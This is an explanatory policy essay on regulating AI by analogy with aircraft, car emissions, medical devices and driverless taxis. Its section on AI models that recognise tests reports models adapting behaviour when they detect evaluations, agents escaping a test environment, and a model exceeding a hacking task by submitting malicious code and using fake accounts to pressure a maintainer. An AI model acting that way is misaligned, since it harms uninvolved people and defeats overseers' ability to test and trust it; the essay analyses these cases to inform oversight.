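A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of dangerous events. A request to find a flaw in a piece of software might come from its owner or from a thief, and the model could give both the same answer. A developer can train another model to recognise dangerous requests, but it will miss some and block some harmless ones. Legislators would have to decide how many errors of each kind to accept.

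Developers can measure some failure rates. If an AI agent completes 30,000 test tasks without a particular failure, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 10,000, and running 30,000 software tests is much cheaper than flying an aircraft for 30,000 hours. But the result applies only to tasks like those tested. Assuming that real tasks will resemble the tested ones is reasonable for a delivery robot's brakes, but poor for a model that people use for everything from homework to computer administration.

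The design of an AI system can also change after it has been assessed. A developer can freeze a version of a model, as Boeing can freeze a set of drawings, but the deployer still writes the prompt and chooses which tools the model can use. Okamoto and colleagues found that a change to the prompt can determine whether a model obeys a regulation. A system may therefore behave quite differently in service than it did in a pre-market assessment, such as those the EU's AI Act provides for high-risk systems.

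Backups are also harder to rely on for AI systems than for aircraft. An engineer can calculate the chance that an aircraft valve and its backup both fail by multiplying two small probabilities, because the valves fail independently. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another, both copies may make the same mistake for the same reason. Unlike a broken valve, an AI system can also look for a way around the backup. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

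These problems are much smaller when the safeguard applies to a narrow channel through which the AI has to act. A bank can refuse any payment above a limit, and a delivery robot's bumper can cut the motor, without anyone knowing what the software was trying to do. The Market Access Rule already covers AI agents that trade shares through a broker, because the broker has to check every order regardless of who or what placed it. Those checks would stop an agent from buying a billion dollars' worth of shares by mistake, but probably not Nerantzi and Sartor's market manipulator, whose orders could each be modest and sensibly priced.

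## Why does approval in advance sometimes fail?

A regulator that approves a product is predicting how it will behave in service. The prediction can be wrong because the maker left something out, because the product behaved differently during the tests, or because the product or its surroundings changed later. Even an accurate prediction does little good if the standard is too low.

### The maker's own account: the Boeing 737 MAX

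The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending an existing type certificate (House Transportation Committee, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, 2020). The MAX was the twelfth model derived from the original 737, so the FAA concentrated on what Boeing had changed. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly it after a short computer course. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

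One of the changes was flight control software called MCAS. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down again each time the pilots pulled it up.

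FAA rules prohibit almost any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic. Boeing graded an MCAS malfunction below catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". According to ASIS International's summary of the House committee's final report, Boeing concealed this finding from the FAA and did not tell pilots that MCAS existed. If the FAA had accepted the test pilot's grade, its rules would have prohibited MCAS from relying on one sensor.

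The FAA group that decided on pilot training also had an outdated description of MCAS. Boeing had first designed the software for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. The group agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Prosecutors later alleged that two Boeing employees had misled the FAA about the change to the software.

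Delegation made such omissions harder to notice. The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees check designs and certify their compliance with the rules on its behalf. Boeing had roughly 1,500 people in this role and paid their salaries, while the FAA office overseeing them had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Better information would not always have been enough. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the committee also found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

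Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases MCAS had reacted to a false sensor reading.

### Boeing in court

The criminal case was about what Boeing employees had told the FAA, not the design of MCAS. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and, the same day, filed an agreement to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and $243.6 million of it a criminal penalty.

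The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) describes how that agreement collapsed. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken it by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea agreement in December 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. By May 2025 the department had agreed not to prosecute.

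In return, Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. It could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but he dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse (Insurance Journal). The Fifth Circuit ruled against the victims' families in March 2026, and in April the families asked the full court to review that decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

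Nobody has gone to prison over the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Prosecutors charged one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of both crashes, paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors. He had left the company with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. In May 2026 he and Boeing were still contesting an investor lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit* (2026).

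The families have had more success in civil court. Boeing admitted in open court that it was fully responsible for the Ethiopian crash (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*), and an Illinois jury awarded one family $29 million (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

The grounding of the MAX cost Boeing around $20 billion, many times the criminal penalties. Like Knight Capital, Boeing already had a strong financial reason to avoid the failure, so a larger fine might not have changed its mistaken belief that pilots would cope. The threat of prison might have done more to deter the concealment, which was deliberate if the prosecutors were right.

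### Repairing the approval process

Congress rewrote parts of the certification process in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move a critical flight control without a pilot's command, and about how that system can fail. The FAA must approve each employee who certifies designs on its behalf, and the law prohibits managers from interfering with their work. The FAA must also check assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating decisions on a new critical feature. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, and the FAA required simulator training.

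These reforms did not end the FAA's dependence on Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The head of the FAA then admitted that the agency had been too hands-off and too focused on auditing paperwork.

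Defenders of approval reply that delegation is unavoidable and usually works. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Fatal accidents had also become much rarer during decades of delegation. This is a good argument for delegating routine checks, but a weaker one for delegating the assessment of MCAS. A few FAA specialists could have re-examined one severity grade if they had known a test pilot disputed it. A court can force a company to hand over its internal messages, though usually only after people have been hurt.

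### Products that behave differently under test

Requiring a standard test can reduce a regulator's dependence on the maker only if the product cannot detect the test. American regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel software detected these conditions from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls properly during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

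Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment. In their 2014 results, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and updated the software, but Californian officials retested the cars and found they still emitted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

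Defenders of advance approval can credit it with part of the solution in the Volkswagen case, because the company needed a new approval for each model year and regulators could demand an explanation without proving anything in court. The European Union has since added road tests to its type approval, which makes test conditions harder for software to recognise.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. American judges sentenced one of its engineers to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years, and a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers in 2025. Intent was easier to prove than in Boeing's case, because software that changes a car's emissions when it detects a test is itself evidence of a plan to cheat.

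### AI models that recognise tests

An AI model can come to treat tests differently without anyone programming it to. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic has tried to measure this by examining its models' internal activity during audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that these figures do not measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

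In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched some safety filters off to see what the model could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) says it caused no real-world harm but was still a serious incident.

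AISI's researchers then reran the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning often described its targets as simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. The model also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleanly because they were being tested, Mythos 5 may have behaved badly partly because it treated real people as part of a test.

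Newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, but AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A good test result can be much less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises none of the tests, 30,000 tasks without a failure support a failure rate below about one in 10,000. If it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 3,000 provide evidence, and they support a limit of only one in 1,000. If it recognises every test, a clean record provides no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

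Testing still catches some problems. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it simulated hacking tasks and found that it made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat such conduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, but a regulator learns much less when a model passes a test than when it fails, even though the developer must pass to sell the model.

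### AI medical devices that change after approval

An approval can go out of date even when the maker is honest and the test is sound. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of which help doctors read scans. Nearly all came through a route called 510(k), which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. The company often does not need a clinical trial.

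The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so small differences can add up along a long chain. In *The Lancet Digital Health* (2023), Muehlematter and colleagues traced more than a third of the cleared AI devices they studied to predicates that did not use AI. A serious fault can also pass along the chain. Kadakia and colleagues reported in *JAMA* (2023) that devices whose predicates had the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to have one themselves.

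*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many faults were there from the start and that better evidence before authorisation might have revealed them. But recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, because some require only a software update and a company that monitors its products carefully may issue more of them.

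Recall counts can also mislead when used to compare routes to market. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) counted 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. Eighty involved devices from the 510(k) route, and 21 involved devices that had full FDA approval. But the FDA clears thousands of devices a year through 510(k) and fully approves only a few dozen new ones, so these numbers do not show that a typical 510(k) device is more dangerous.

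Software can also perform differently when nobody has changed it. In the spring of 2020, a widely used program that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, produced 43% more alerts a day across 24 American hospitals, even though they had 35% fewer patients. Covid had changed the mix of patients. The FDA had not cleared this program, but a cleared one could have had the same problem.

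Retraining may fix this, but a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new clearance. Companies therefore had a reason to leave an outdated model in place. In 2022 Congress gave them an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. When a company first applies, it describes the changes it expects to make, their risks and how it will test each one. If the FDA agrees, the company can later make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of software that reads lung scans might plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if it finds at least 94% of the tumours in a set of images reserved for testing.

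These plans are a strong reply to the complaint that approval freezes technology, because the FDA approves a method of changing the device as well as the device itself. But the company carries out the later tests, so the FDA again depends on the company's own account. The plans also cover only changes that somebody thought of beforehand. That may be enough for software that reads scans, but nobody could write a complete plan for a general-purpose model, because its deployers can change what it does by writing a new prompt.

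### A standard set too low

Regulators sometimes require less safety than companies would have provided anyway. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that such a rule can make a product less safe than no rule at all.

In their simplest model, two companies work on a product in turn. A creator builds a general-purpose AI model and brings it to safety level β<sub>0</sub>. A specialist adapts the model for a particular use and can raise its safety to β<sub>1</sub>. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is *r* × β<sub>1</sub>. The creator receives a share δ of it and the specialist receives the rest. The cost of safety work rises with the square of the improvement, which gives these profits:

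- creator: δ*r*β<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>
- specialist: (1 − δ)*r*β<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The constants *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> determine how expensive safety work is for each company. The values in the table come from these formulas, with *c*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *r* set to 1, and assume that the companies split revenue equally.

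| Minimum safety required | Creator's level | Final level | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 from the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 from the creator and 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25 to safety. If the law requires 0.49 from the specialist, the creator can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to meet the requirement before it can sell anything. The specialist still earns a tiny profit, so it stays in business. The creator saves more than it loses in revenue, and the product ends up slightly less safe.

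With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so the rule can reduce safety by up to a quarter. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the creator earns more by contributing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum is harmful however the revenue is shared, provided that both companies get some of it, costs take this quadratic form and the rule applies only to the specialist. A minimum just below the unregulated level always has this effect.

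The result also assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it, and that the specialist can make up for the creator's neglect. A specialist may be able to add a filter to a chatbot but be unable to remove a dangerous tendency from the underlying model. Laufer and colleagues do not test their theoretical model against data from real companies, so they show that the danger is possible but not how common it is.

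The proposed remedy is to regulate both companies. In the last row of the table, the product is twice as safe as it would be without rules, and both companies earn more. Each company already wanted the other to do more safety work, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do it.

Shavell recommended a low minimum safety standard alongside liability, as did Kolstad and colleagues, but in their models one party alone decides how much care to take. The case for a low minimum is weaker when two companies share the work. If expected damages fell steadily as the product became safer, they would affect the companies' choices in the same way as extra revenue. Liability would then raise the level of safety the companies chose without a minimum, but a minimum just below that new level could still backfire.

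### Harms that nobody foresaw

Approval in advance cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of, even with better evidence and higher standards. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that AI systems behave unexpectedly and depend heavily on their surroundings, so no prior assessment can reliably anticipate harms that appear only in use. It concludes that lawmakers should focus more on what happens after harm, including liability and compensation.

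The AISI incident supports the first part of this argument, since a body that specialises in testing dangerous models did not expect one to pressure a stranger through fake accounts. But the conclusion only partly follows, because a developer often cannot foresee a harm that the regulator missed, and a penalty does little about a risk nobody has noticed. Strict liability at least gives developers a reason to look for such risks, whereas negligence usually covers only foreseeable ones.

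Continuing supervision has the advantage when the same harm could happen again. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA could have grounded every MAX immediately, but it let them fly while Boeing worked on the software, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about three months later. The two crashes were 19 weeks apart, far too short a time for a lawsuit to establish what had gone wrong. An agency with the power to stop an activity can act within days, but it may need a rule about when it must, as the MAX case shows.

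*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* itself describes the regulatory sandbox, which is closer to supervision than to liability. In a sandbox, a company tries out its product on a limited scale while the regulator watches, so that both can learn about risks that no audit had revealed. Neither a sandbox nor a damages award helps much if the first accident is catastrophic, but for smaller harms, unpredictability is at least as strong a reason for supervision as for liability.

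Supervision works only if somebody can tell what the system is doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight during use is becoming more important because developers cannot guarantee how their agents will behave, but that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. If those properties keep weakening, regulators will have more reason to restrict what an agent can reach, for example with a cap on payments.

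## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Driverless taxis have a fuller public record than any other automated system that acts among strangers. Companies have run them in ordinary traffic for years, under different legal systems, and American regulators require the companies to report crashes. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. Waymo develops the software, owns the cars and runs the service, so its victims know whom to sue and can expect it to be able to pay.

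### Who has to agree before a car drives itself

American carmakers certify that their own automated vehicles meet federal safety standards, as they do for cars with stability control. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not how well software drives. A company that adds an automated driver to an ordinary car therefore doesn't need federal permission to put it on the road. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. For software, a recall usually means a remote update.

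Congress has been trying to write a national law since at least 2017, when a bill passed the House and stalled in the Senate. In July 2026 the Trump administration was still developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It is also removing older rules that assume a human driver. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, and the head of NHTSA has said the agency will consider doing the same for steering wheels.

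California adds its own rules, which require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its cars. The minimum for light vehicles is 50,000 miles at each stage (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised rules that also tightened the requirements for a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicles are safe enough. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

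In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless cars. Since the end of May 2026, a newer law has required companies to get state authorisation before carrying passengers. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that companies must certify in writing that their vehicles can obey traffic law. Authorisation therefore depends largely on the company's own word.

In the European Union, type approval covers the automated driving system as well as the vehicle. A national authority examines the maker's safety processes and test results and can run its own tests. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles limited each approved type to 1,500 vehicles a year, which is enough for taxi and shuttle trials but very few for a mass-market car. China also grants permission narrowly. TechInsights (2026) describes trials of automated cars by the carmakers BAIC and Chang'an on public roads, at low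 speed and in a single lane.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearest about who is responsible for the driving. The government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and the authorisation names a company that is responsible for how it drives. The vehicle must meet the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Prosecutors can't charge the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", for how the car drives while the system is driving. A 2018 Act also protects that person from civil claims, according to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025). The insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

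The British regulator will be able to fine the company or suspend its authorisation. Withholding safety information is a crime, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured. The Act therefore combines authorisation before use with liability afterwards. It also makes it harder to blame the nearest human for an automated system's failures, a practice Elish criticised. But the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027, after smaller pilots, so there is little experience of it yet.

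### A ticket with no driver

Much traffic law assumes there is a driver to punish. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but they couldn't issue a ticket because it had no human driver.

Since 1 July 2026, a Californian officer in this position has been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that the notice is coming, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix it, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, as The Washington Times (2026) reports.

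Regulation through the permit suits a fleet better than a fine does. A Waymo's illegal U-turn may come from software that every other Waymo is running, so it can be stronger evidence about the rest of the fleet than one human driver's U-turn is about other drivers. The permit also gives the DMV power over the whole fleet, whereas a fine for one turn would cost the company almost nothing.

The statute behind the notices also contains a design mandate. When an emergency official sends a message marking an area as closed, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it, according to Plural Policy's summary. Such a message might have helped in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026, when a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting and a police officer had to get in and move the car.

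### How often Waymo's cars injure people

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, compared the company's crash rates with those of human drivers. The study covers Waymo's driving with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from its mandatory reports to NHTSA and based the human benchmark on official crash and mileage records, adjusted to match the places, road types and vehicle types involved.

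| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with the human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% lower |
| Suspected serious injury or death, all types | 85% lower |

The researchers found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse. Waymo has since reported on its website a 91% reduction in crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles.

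Part of the difference, though not most of it, depends on how the researchers counted human crashes. Waymo has to report its crashes, but people often don't report minor ones, so the researchers raised the human rate on the assumption that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 92% reduction for pedestrians would be about 88%.

The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, makes part of that comparison. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. Liability makes a company pay for such claims, so on this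 evidence Waymo should pay far less than a taxi fleet with human drivers.

There is much less evidence about deaths. The United States has roughly 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause fewer than one on average over the study's 56.7 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The 56.7 million miles also exclude freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

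Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision, such as when a car blocked the ambulance in Austin or when cars drove past stopped school buses.

### Cruise loses its permit

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, and drove away. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

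Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another agency ten days later. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Cruise hired a law firm, which later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, that a poor internet connection had interfered, and that the employees had failed to mention the dragging.

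The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were not safe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide, including in states whose officials had not acted. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a crash, and its chief executive resigned.

The financial penalties came much later and were small. California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. As in Boeing's case, the criminal charge concerned what employees had told a regulator, not the design. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million to $12 million that GM reportedly paid the injured woman.

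In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited the time and money needed to expand in a crowded market. The suspension had made expansion harder by stopping Cruise's revenue and damaging its reputation, but GM might have stopped the funding anyway because of the expense.

Even this quick response depended partly on luck. The DMV acted 11 days after it learned about the dragging, but it might have learned much later if no other agency had seen the full video. California's permit let officials stop the fleet, but they needed more than the permit to find out what had happened.

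### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and an arm with a stop sign that swings out while children get on or off. Other drivers have to stop until the bus driver folds the arm away.

Waymo's software had a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and emergency vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The fault lay in how the feature and the new predictions worked together, though each had a sensible purpose.

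On 22 September a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its stop arm, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a news report. Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often. They found the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

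Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymo cars passing the buses illegally. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law.

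Waymo refused. Texas had no permit that officials could suspend, and the district could only threaten to go to court. NHTSA emailed Waymo four days after the letter to ask whether it had stopped or planned to. On 5 December Waymo announced a voluntary recall but said it would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

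The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update, so it took no cars off the road and changed no software. It did put the defect and the remedy on the public record, which later gave NHTSA something specific to check.

### Did the violations stop?

The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the fix. These five are weak evidence against the update, because all 19 violations had occurred by 14 November, when some cars had not yet received it. Later violations are stronger evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in early December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*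 reports two or three more violations after the test.

The violation on 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus. The November update could not have prevented this violation, because the car had stopped correctly and drove on only after a person gave it the wrong answer.

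By early March the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets, six more than in November, so violations had fallen from about three every two weeks to fewer than one. Bot Mutiny (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

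The update clearly did not end the problem, but it may have made incidents less frequent. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, and the period after the update was much longer than the period before it. Suppose Waymos passed two buses a week for eight weeks before the update, then one every two weeks over 36 weeks of school. Most of the incidents, 18 out of 34, would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by three-quarters.

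### What the tickets achieved

Austin avoided the ticket problem because a city ordinance sends school bus tickets to the vehicle's registered owner. Waymo paid all of these tickets on time. At $300 each, 25 tickets come to $7,500.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". According to the district, about 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a whole fleet meets far more school buses than one driver does. Many of those drivers might also have avoided a second ticket even if the first had not deterred them.

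Pickford was still right that the cars learned nothing from the tickets, since only an engineer could change the software. Waymo's engineers changed it in October. The company's filing attributes the change to an analysis of rising violations and doesn't mention the cost of tickets. The tickets may have helped as evidence of the fault, but it is hard to believe that their cost contributed to the change.

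### How fast each tool worked

The table shows the time to each response, counted from the Cruise crash on 2 October 2023 or from 22 September 2025, the date of the first school bus incident that Waymo traced to the software fault.

| Response | Date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| **Cruise** | | |
| California suspends the permits | 24 October 2023 | 22 days |
| Cruise recalls its cars | November 2023 | About 5 weeks |
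| NHTSA imposes a civil penalty | September 2024 | About 12 months |
| Cruise agrees to a criminal fine | November 2024 | About 13 months |
| **Waymo** | | |
| First ticket linked to the fault | 25 September 2025 | 3 days |
| NHTSA opens an investigation | 17 October 2025 | 25 days |
| Update reaches every affected car | 17 November 2025 | 8 weeks |
| Waymo files the recall | 10 December 2025 | 11 weeks |
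| NHTSA opens an inquiry into the remedy | 6 November 2026 | About 13 months |

The ticket was the fastest response and probably the weakest. California suspended Cruise's permits slightly faster than NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo. The suspension also stopped the cars, while NHTSA only asked questions. Officials could suspend the permits without waiting for a court to establish fault, as they can when grounding an aircraft.

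That speed does harm when officials act against a fleet that is safer than the traffic around it. If Waymo's crash figures are roughly right, taking all its cars off the road would put many passengers back into cars with human drivers. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames trial lawyers for delaying safer vehicles, and the same objection applies to an agency that suspends a fleet too readily. But an agency can also issue narrower orders under a permit. An order covering the hours that Austin's school district wanted would have kept Waymo's cars off the road for about eight hours on a school day while engineers dealt with the fault.

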